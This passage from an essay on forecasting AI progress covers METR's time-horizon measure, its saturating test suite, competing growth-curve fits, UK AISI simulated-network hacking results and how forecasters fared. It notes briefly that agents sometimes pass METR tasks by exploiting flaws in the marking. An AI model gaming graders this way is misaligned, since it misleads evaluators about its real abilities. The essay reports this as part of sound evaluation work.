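The electricity use of data centres is hard to forecast because its growth is the small difference between two large trends, the growth of computing and the improvement in energy efficiency. In *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020), Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated that computing in the world's data centres grew 6.5-fold from 2010 to 2018, while electricity use grew only 6%. That means computing grew by about 26% a year and energy efficiency by about 25%. If efficiency had improved by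 only 10% a year, electricity use would have grown by about 15% a year and roughly tripled by 2018. Extrapolating from computing alone would therefore have greatly overestimated electricity use. A forecast based only on past electricity use would also have missed how much its slow growth depended on efficiency continuing to improve.

The International Energy Agency has recently lowered its global forecasts of electricity use by data centres. In January 2024, it expected data centres and cryptocurrencies to use between 620 and 1,050 terawatt-hours in 2026, with a central figure of just over 800, including about 160 for cryptocurrencies. Its 2025 report *Energy and AI* estimated that data centres, excluding cryptocurrencies, used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and would use about 945 in 2030. Growth at a constant percentage rate between those two figures gives about 550 for 2026, compared with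 roughly 640 in the earlier forecast after excluding cryptocurrencies.

Even the figures for past years are partly estimates, based on data such as server shipments and on assumptions about how heavily the servers are used. Between its 2016 and 2024 reports, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory lowered its estimate of electricity use in 2014 from 70 terawatt-hours to 58. This 12 terawatt-hour cut is four times the growth the laboratory had originally projected for the following six years.

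## METR's time-horizon curve and the limits of its test suite

AI capability cannot be measured as directly as a data centre's electricity use or its number of chips. METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to express it in an everyday unit, so arguments about whether capability grows exponentially are often about METR's chart. The chart depends on a fixed set of test tasks, and by early 2026 the best AI systems could do most of them.

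### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they try to finish each task as fast as they can. A task typically gets about four human attempts, as Nguyen and Fithian describe, and METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For the 29% of tasks without valid human times, it used an expert's figure instead.

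An AI agent (a language model with software that lets it run code and use other tools) then attempts each task six times. A program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR's staff review suspicious successes, since agents sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the marking. The agent's own speed does not count, though agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do.

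Finally, METR fits a curve for each system. If p is the probability of success and t is the human time in minutes, the curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t).

The left-hand side, called the logit of p, is zero when p is 50%, positive above that and negative below. A better system has a higher α, while β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting the left-hand side to zero gives the time horizon, t = 2^(α/β).

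A system with an α of 5 and a β of 0.6, both invented values, would have a time horizon of 2^(5/0.6), or about 320 minutes. That matches the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% |
| 30 minutes | 89% |
| 65 minutes | 80% |
| 5 hours 20 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 28% |
| 30 hours | 18% |

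The curve falls slowly, so small differences in success rate change the time horizon a lot. If this system solved 60% of the 320-minute tasks instead of 50%, and β stayed the same, its time horizon would be 1.6 times as long.

A 50% success rate at a given task length is partly an average of tasks that a system reliably completes and tasks that it reliably fails. In the evaluation where METR put GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all systems, Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. Running the same task many times therefore gives much less information than running many different tasks.

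METR's contractors have never seen the project before, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. Someone who knew the project would probably be faster. Nearly all the tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and all have a clear definition of success. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons. In video understanding, the time a task takes humans was a poor predictor of whether AI would succeed, so the measure hardly works there.

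### A trend that has sped up

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models' time horizons had doubled about every 7 months since 2019, and growth was already speeding up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days for 2024 and about 210 historically. METR's January 2026 revision gave 89 days for models since 2024, while its old tasks would have given 109. The latest figure, from November 2026, is about 110 days (3.6 months).

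Among these recent estimates, a doubling time of 135 days means 6.5-fold growth a year, and one of 89 days means 17-fold. Anyone extrapolating more than a year or so ahead has to choose between them, and the choice depends on which models and tasks to include.

METR compared the exponential curve with a linear and a hyperbolic one, using models from early 2019 to March 2025. Hyperbolic growth is a form of superexponential growth that would reach infinity on a definite date. The exponential fitted far better than either alternative.

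Later data illustrate the problem with a straight line. METR's revised time-horizon estimates are 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. A straight line between these two points gives just over four hours for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, while steady doubling gives 1 hour 56 minutes. METR's estimate for o3 was 2 hours 1 minute, which is close to the doubling figure and about half the straight-line one.

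The case against a hyperbolic curve is weaker, because METR's comparison stopped before most of the recent speed-up. Epoch AI later found that two exponentials, with a break around the first reasoning models, fit the data well. That is stronger evidence against a hyperbolic curve, but it is not conclusive.

The trend also depends on measurements of how long tasks take people, which METR treats as exact although they come from a few attempts or an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, let these times vary within their uncertainty and recalculated the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the time horizons were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3.

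If every human completion time is wrong by the same factor, all the points on a logarithmic chart move up or down together, and the slope, which determines the doubling time, stays the same. Only an error that varies with task length can change the slope.

METR might have made such an error by giving harder tasks to stronger people. There are 9.9 doublings between one minute and 16 hours. If the 16-hour tasks would take a typical expert 32 hours, but the one-minute estimates are correct, there are 10.9 doublings, and the true doubling time is about 9% shorter than the published one. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR. Even so, the error would have to be very large for the true growth not to be exponential.

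### The case for an S-shaped curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, made the most detailed case that growth was about to level off. They took METR's estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted

h = γ × σ(δ1 × d + δ2),

where h is the time horizon, d is the release date, σ is the standard S-shaped curve and γ is the ceiling. METR had reported that S-shaped fits put the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues got 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. Their curve also had a much smaller average squared error than METR's exponential, 27 against 340.

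Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair to METR, which minimised errors in the logarithm of the time horizon. Their own fit minimised errors in the time horizon itself, which gives almost all the weight to the newest models. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon of 173 minutes by 20% adds about 1,200 to the total squared error, while doubling GPT-4's old estimate of 5.4 minutes adds only 29. The first five years of growth therefore have little effect on the curve, and a few models from 2025 determine where it bends.

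Their second argument is better, because it offers a reason for the slowdown. They treat a model's time horizon as the product of two technologies:

h = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning).

The first term is the quality of the underlying language model, and the second is the extra ability it gains from training in step-by-step reasoning. Each follows an S-shaped curve. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of such curves, spaced evenly in time, can grow roughly exponentially until the last curve passes its inflection point, after which the product levels off. In their fit, the inflection point was in November 2024 for base models and would be in June 2026 for reasoning. If so, exponential growth will continue only as long as people keep inventing new technologies, which isn't guaranteed.

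Later systems allow a check on both versions. At the time, METR estimated time horizons of 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for Grok 4 in July. Since the inflection comes at half the ceiling, an inflection in June implies a ceiling of about three and a half hours. The table's last column starts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes in November 2025 and doubles it every 7 months.

| METR's estimate published | System | Time horizon | Ceiling of the single S-shaped curve | Doubling every 7 months |
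|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 3.5 hours | 3.2 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 3.5 hours | 3.9 hours |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 16 hours or more | 3.5 hours | 5.0 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 40 hours | 3.5 hours | 9.5 hours |

The single curve failed almost immediately, because the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was already above the curve's ceiling, although the interval for that estimate started below two hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, even the lower end of the interval, 5.3 hours, was too high for the curve. METR changed its tasks in January 2026, but this raised the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 by only 11%, so the change cannot explain why the curve failed.

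The second version takes longer to test because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, by which time both were too low. Under the S-shaped version, time horizons should have flattened after July, but GPT-6 Astra's was more than twice what METR had reported for Claude Mythos Preview in May. METR measured GPT-6 Astra with new tasks, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others. Even so, the change of tasks seems unlikely to have hidden a plateau.

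Ge and colleagues presented their curves as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast, and asked others to judge the competing models on new data. The new data did not fit their curves. They did not fit the 7-month doubling time either, which gave only about a quarter of the level reached in November 2026.

Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* responds to arguments of this kind. It argues that growth has to level off eventually, but that this does little to show when. The essay's rule is that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. Under that rule, METR's seven-year-old trend had only about a 5% chance of ending between February and July 2026.

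There is, however, a decent causal argument for slower growth. Developers used little computing power for reinforcement learning in the first reasoning models, so they could raise the amount very quickly. Once reinforcement learning uses a large share of all training compute, that use can grow only as fast as the total. This would lengthen the doubling time towards its earlier value, a much milder slowdown than a plateau.

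### Equal ratios and unequal difficulty

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this by putting a flexible function f in place of the straight line:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log2 t).

All 26 AI systems in their data have the same f. If METR's assumption were exactly right, f would be a straight line, but it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. They therefore concluded that some tenfold steps in the time horizon are much easier than others.

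To check whether the bend was real, they repeatedly hid a fifth of the task families, fitted the curves to the rest and predicted the hidden results. Their two models did better than METR's approach on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from systems with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For some of these, the new estimates fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves were almost the same.

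Their method also gives each system an ability score, α, without using release dates or converting difficulty back into minutes. Oddly, when they rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, the scores matched METR's published time horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected time horizons did. METR's straight line passes through the flat stretch, so over that range its chart probably reflects general ability on the tasks better than it reflects task length.

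This means that the flat stretch did not create the exponential growth on METR's chart, but it is less certain what a time horizon of ten minutes meant in practice.

The finding matters more for the future, because METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours and nobody knows how difficulty rises beyond that. If difficulty stays flat between week-long and month-long tasks, a small improvement in AI could multiply the time horizon several times. If it rises steeply, time horizons could stall while systems keep improving. Either case would bend the curve in a way that looks like a change in the pace of AI progress, and telling the difference would require separate estimates of task difficulty.

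### How the suite ran out

METR saw that it was running out of hard tasks. Its January 2026 revision raised the number of tasks in its suite from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This helped briefly. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

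A month later, Claude Opus 4.6's interval extended to 66 hours, about 5.5 times the central estimate of 12 hours, so the gain in precision had been lost. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally and considered the test nearly saturated. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. Suppose a time horizon depended on these five alone, each took 20 hours, and β was 0.6 as before. A system that solved three of them would have a time horizon of 32 hours, and a system that solved four would have one of 99 hours. For a system that solved all five, the formula would give no upper limit. In practice the shorter tasks also affect the fit, but they do little to separate systems that pass nearly all of them. Repeating the five long tasks more often would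 not help much, because a system tends to get the same result each time.

A saturated test can also make exponential growth appear to have ended. If METR had kept using its old tasks and recorded every new system as "about 16 hours", the chart would have gone flat in the middle of 2026, just when Ge and colleagues' second model predicted a plateau. Someone who saw only the chart might have concluded that the prediction was right. Tests can overstate growth too, because one lucky success on a very long task can raise an estimate from one working week to several.

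### METR's new tests

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's replacement test suite. The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and open-ended tasks related to AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The doubling time of 3.6 months quoted above also comes from this update, so there is no sign that growth on tasks with checkable answers is stopping.

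The human times in the new set are mostly expert estimates. Errors in them have little effect on the doubling time if experts misjudge a one-day task and a one-week task by the same factor. True growth is faster than the chart shows if they underestimate the longer task more, and slower if they overestimate it more. METR's old set also relied on some estimates, but it had many measured times for shorter tasks.

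AI systems did less well on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. In the other, systems graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, so these weaker results are not surprising.

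Models have also made some progress on tasks that require judgement. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But a few verbal grades are not enough to calculate a growth rate. METR has only a small number of such tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. The evidence is therefore far too limited to support confidence that judgement is improving exponentially, or that it is not.

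*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's curve with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, time horizons on tasks that employees had assigned were only about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 times as long for OpenAI, or roughly nine hours, and 41 times as long for Google, or roughly six hours. Naam concludes that the famous charts greatly overstate what AI can do in real research.

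This is a fair warning about levels. However, the extrapolated figures are converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured directly. Part of the gap may also come from whose completion times are used. An employee who knows the project might need half an hour for something that would take METR's contractors several hours.

The gap is somewhat smaller at a success rate of 50%. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50% time horizon of around two hours, about a twentieth of GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a working week on METR's tasks.

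It is less clear whether AI is improving more slowly on real work. OpenAI's figure for those tasks was 23% in March. If success falls off with length as in the worked example, the rise to 46% corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon about every four months, which is close to METR's rate. Naam found that growth at 80% success between June and October was much slower than the extrapolations implied. Employees also change which tasks they give AI as it improves, probably choosing harder ones. A few months of data cannot settle the question, but it is worth following because the gap between test performance and real work affects the doubling time only if it widens.

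### Simulated networks at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute has run into the same problem with a different kind of test, in which AI agents try to break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. On 1 December, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten its hardest network, on which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, without human help in every run they completed.

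The conditions favoured the models. Their safeguards were off, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup mistake gave them more initial access than the institute had intended. The result is therefore weak evidence about how they would do against a well-defended company. But the network was hardened, had no deliberate way in, and was meant to be difficult for the best systems.

Less than eight months passed between the first success on the small network and consistent success on the hardest one. These two results cannot show exponential growth because they give no common scale for how much harder the second network was. A single network can also go from impossible to routine between two generations of models, with hardly any warning. METR's 228 tasks became solvable a few at a time, which made the trend much easier to see.

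### The cost of longer tests

Evaluators can keep building harder tests, but timing people on them will soon become impractical. Suppose METR wanted 30 new tasks, each with four human attempts. If each task takes 16 hours, the attempts add up to 1,920 hours, or about one person-year. If each takes 160 hours, roughly a working month, the total is 19,200 hours, or about ten person-years.

This tenfold increase in length adds only 3.3 doublings to the range of the test. AI systems would cover that range in almost two years if their time horizon doubled every 7 months, but in one year if it doubled every 3.6 months. To keep up with the current trend, METR would therefore have to spend about ten times as much on timing each year as the year before. A wealthy funder could pay for one or two such increases, but hardly for a decade of them.

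Spending more money also can't shorten the attempts much. METR chooses tasks that people can't easily split into independent parts, because otherwise a thousand one-hour problems would count as a thousand-hour task. A six-month task therefore takes someone about six months, and the longest time horizon grows another 3.2-fold in that time. The test could be out of date before METR knows how long its tasks take.

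Estimating how long tasks take people avoids the delay of timing them but makes the scale less certain. METR mostly uses estimates in its new task set. Timing people on a small random sample of the long tasks would probably be sensible, mainly to check whether the estimates get worse as tasks get longer. Evaluators can also study real work directly, as METR has done inside Anthropic, but they then depend on a company for access.

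AI systems may eventually build the tests themselves. METR's evaluation-design task measures almost exactly this ability, and its researchers have not yet found a design they would use. If that changes, writing tasks will take much less work, but people will still have to judge whether the tasks measure anything important. Evaluators would also have to be careful about letting a system design the test that it or its successors will take.

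## Forecasts for 2025 and 2026 compared with what happened

Late in 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 took part. They forecast scores on five benchmarks, the revenue of three AI companies and public concern about technology, among other things. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the results. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, so two of the benchmarks have a second starting score, in brackets.

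| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 matches a human expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% (72%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
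| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good on the whole, with errors in both directions. The logits of the scores, as used in METR's formula, are a better measure of the size of these errors than percentage points. On that scale, forecasters expected about half the progress that occurred on Cybench and about twice the progress that occurred on SWE-bench Verified after o3. A general tendency to underestimate growth cannot explain both errors.

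Some people who explained their Cybench forecasts had expected the test to be hard instead of extrapolating the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. For SWE-bench Verified, some argued that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores start to climb. This is often true, but SWE-bench Verified had not saturated by the end of 2025.

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck, because the median was about 30% too low in answers given before the o3 announcement and about 10% too high in answers given after it, and the two errors largely cancelled out. People who answered after the announcement seem to have overreacted slightly to one big jump. The new starting score of 24% was OpenAI's own measurement, while Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was about 19%.

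A few people extrapolated to RE-Bench scores above the highest achievable score, which was about 1.82 according to the survey's own figures.

Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. An average of 81% of these ranges contained the answer across the five benchmarks, but only 58% did for revenue. On the benchmarks, participants judged their own accuracy far better than the students in Cordes and colleagues' experiment, who were right much less often than they expected. However, only about 130 to 150 people gave a valid range for each benchmark.

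Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, but three questions are too few to show much.

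### An outdated revenue figure

The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave the companies' current annualised revenue (one month's revenue times 12) as $4.7 billion. That figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by the end of that year the true total was about $6.4 billion.

The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the outdated figure. The same growth from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion. Actual growth was about 4.8-fold, or 1.4 times the forecast growth. The starting figure was also too low by a factor of about 1.4, so the two errors contributed about equally to the underestimate if people simply multiplied the figure they saw.

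Epoch AI attributes more of the error to participants' low expectations of growth. Many of those who explained their forecasts seemed to expect revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19 billion even from the correct starting figure. But participants who trusted the survey's starting figure would have forecast too low even if they had judged growth perfectly.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about public concern and overestimated its growth. They expected the share of Americans who named technology as the most important problem to grow about fivefold, but it grew by only about half.

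These results are weak evidence of how well most people forecast AI. AI Digest recruited participants mainly through X and its newsletter, and 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI. They probably know the trends unusually well, and the median of several hundred forecasts is usually more accurate than a typical individual's. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, yet the group still underestimated revenue.

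Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected such machines later. Those who expected them later scored slightly higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon

Cotra came third in the survey, although she overestimated most of the benchmarks and predicted only about $17 billion in revenue. In January 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon at about 5 hours, her median forecast was 24 hours. She later recalled giving a 20% chance to less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance to more than about 40.

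Claude Opus 4.5 came out about 13 months before the end of 2026. The table shows how long a 5-hour time horizon would become after 13 months of growth at several published doubling times. The rates for 2024 alone and for 2025 alone are from ryan_greenblatt.

| Period used to estimate growth | Doubling time | Time horizon after 13 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 18 hours |
| 2024 | 185 days | 22 hours |
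| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 38 hours |
| Since 2023, on METR's revised tasks | 131 days | 41 hours |
| 2024 and 2025 | 105 days | 68 hours |
| Since 2024, on METR's revised tasks | 89 days | 109 hours |

The choice of period therefore changes the answer by a factor of six, even though the compounding is correct in every row. A long period gives more data, but most of it may predate the change in growth rate, while a short period reflects the current rate better but depends on only a few models.

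The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised her forecast to 24 hours to allow for the possibility that growth had sped up. Her forecast implies a doubling time of about 5.7 months, much closer to the old trend than to the new one.

A compromise between two trends also depends on what is averaged. Doubling times of 7 months and 105 days give forecasts of 18 and 68 hours. With equal weights, averaging the doubling times gives 28 hours, averaging the number of doublings gives 35 hours, and averaging the two forecasts gives 43 hours. All three compromises will be wrong if either trend continues. Reporting both original forecasts, with a probability for each trend, would be more informative.

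In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd describes making the same mistake. His earlier forecasts were often halfway between the trends before and after 2024, and progress then followed the faster one. He also admits that he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Psychologists find a similar error in the laboratory, but Todd made it while writing about AI professionally.

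Only weeks after Cotra's forecast, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. On 5 March, she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative and guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. She also relied on the model's results on individual tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that would take people more than eight hours.

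Cotra also had a theoretical reason to expect superexponential growth. People can rarely divide a one-hour task among several workers, but they can usually divide a project that takes months. If AI systems can reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might manage a large project while others do the parts. The time horizon could then rise very quickly even if the underlying models didn't improve as much. She doubted that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well might take a person two months.

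So far, Cotra's revised forecast looks too high. If the working week Faisal reported for the best models in November means a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours, that is 1.7 times her first forecast and at the top of its range. Reaching 100 hours would take another 1.3 doublings, or almost five months at METR's latest rate. At the end of December, the revised forecast may be too high by about the same factor as the first was too low.

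Cotra's revenue forecast for 2026 already looks too low. She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $110 billion in December, but Todd notes that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July. She also thought it unlikely that AI would be able to write a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science by the end of the year. In September, as Live Science reported, OpenAI published its AI agents' computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

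### A panel of experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute has put similar questions to a more carefully chosen group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

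The forecasts in the table are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute asked about the 80% time horizon in a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The record when the survey began was 1.5 hours. The doubling times are calculated from growth between the start of the survey and the end of the year.

| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Implied doubling time | Median year for reaching 8 hours |
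|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months | 2037 |

The experts and superforecasters predicted growth very close to METR's long-run trend, a doubling every 7 months. If the record had doubled every 105 days, it would have reached about 8 hours by the end of the year.

Their forecasts of when the time horizon will reach 8 hours are harder to reconcile with exponential growth. If the time horizon kept doubling as fast as they expected it to in 2026, it would reach 8 hours around September 2027. If it rose by the same number of hours each month, it would get there in the second half of 2028. The superforecasters' median of 2028 therefore fits linear growth, and the experts' median of 2030 is later than even linear growth would imply.

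This might be exponential growth bias, but the panel may also have expected progress to slow. The median answers to two questions may also come from different people. The institute could learn more by asking each participant to make forecasts for several dates and checking whether the implied growth rate falls.

On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR put the 80% time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This was already above the public's forecast for December, and the other two groups' forecasts were only 10% to 13% higher. As in the AI Digest survey, the forecasts were low partly because the starting figure understated what existing systems could do. If the experts had applied the same growth to the new figure, they would have predicted about 7 hours. Todd, a member of the panel, had forecast 6 hours, and in October he thought this was on track.

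The panel did worse on mathematics. In 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. According to Todd, the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. Only 23% of the experts had expected a score of at least 90% by 2030.

The median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution within about a year. If the chance were the same each year, 60% over 15 years would mean about 6% a year, so this was a surprise but did not refute the forecast. AI researchers in general were further off. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of this kind.

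Todd concludes that almost everyone except the leaders of AI companies has recently underestimated AI progress. This seems broadly right for test scores and revenue, but he chose which forecasts to compare. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far.

The panel has changed its views only slightly. The institute asks participants to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. If AI comes to outperform most professionals at office work, the median expert expects the panel to recognise this in 2050.

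### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has revised its views much more sharply. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI fully automates programming and then reaches superintelligence, both within 2027. The table shows how the group's median dates have changed. These dates come from its members' judgements or models.

| When | Milestone | Median date |
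|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2027 or 2028, depending on the model (Eli Lifland) |
| May 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2029, from a revised model (Lifland) |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Daniel Kokotajlo) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Around the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 (all the authors) |

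The first two rows come from AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025). The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the arrival of an automated coder as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A superhuman AI researcher is a higher bar, because AI must also replace the best human researchers. The November forecast is therefore an even bigger change than the difference in dates.

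Forecasters who revise back and forth are not necessarily overreacting. Good forecasters change their minds when they learn something new, but nobody should be able to predict the direction of the change in advance. If a group's forecasts regularly moved too far after each surprise and then moved back, others could improve on them by discounting every revision. Five revisions, some to the model and some to the milestone, are too few to test for this.

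The group's progress reports suggest that it was somewhat too pessimistic about the pace of AI progress in early 2026. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. A later update raised this to 75%, and by August the group's range was 70% to 90%. The estimate also depended on the method, since averaging over individual predictions instead of categories already gave 75% in February. The scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year.

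The main reason for the November change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues used this estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) to calculate that AI itself was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's.

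Something so unexpected should change a forecast a lot if it really happened, but the estimate might also be wrong. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 4% chance of such a speed-up, and METR would be ten times as likely to report one if it were real than if it were not. The chance then rises to

(0.04 × 10) / (0.04 × 10 + 0.96) = 29%.

To raise the chance from 4% to 50%, the report would have to be 24 times as likely if the hypothesis were true as if it were false. Lifland and colleagues could reasonably answer that 4% was too low, and they do look for faults in their model. If it was too low, the next forecast from a similar model also deserves less trust.

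METR said it would not be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. If AI accounts for 80% of this on a logarithmic scale, an assumption that reproduces the figure of 1.7, its contribution is between about 1.2-fold and 2.4-fold. In one of their calculations, Lifland and colleagues assume a 1.2-fold contribution in May 2026. At the bottom of METR's range, AI's contribution would have barely grown since then.

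However, their forecast rests on more than one curve. Extending the recent rate of progress without further acceleration gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. An exponential extrapolation of employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. When the forecasters kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7-fold figure for November, the median was February 2027, but adding the May estimate made it later. These methods share some data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

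The same caution applies to other people who changed their minds at the same time. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Many of them were responding to the same METR report. Mowshowitz also notes that many sceptics remain.

If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the group will have been wrong to lengthen its forecasts in 2025. Much slower progress would instead make the November revision look like an overreaction. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, so a pause would not show whether the revisions were right.

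### Extrapolating abilities and effects

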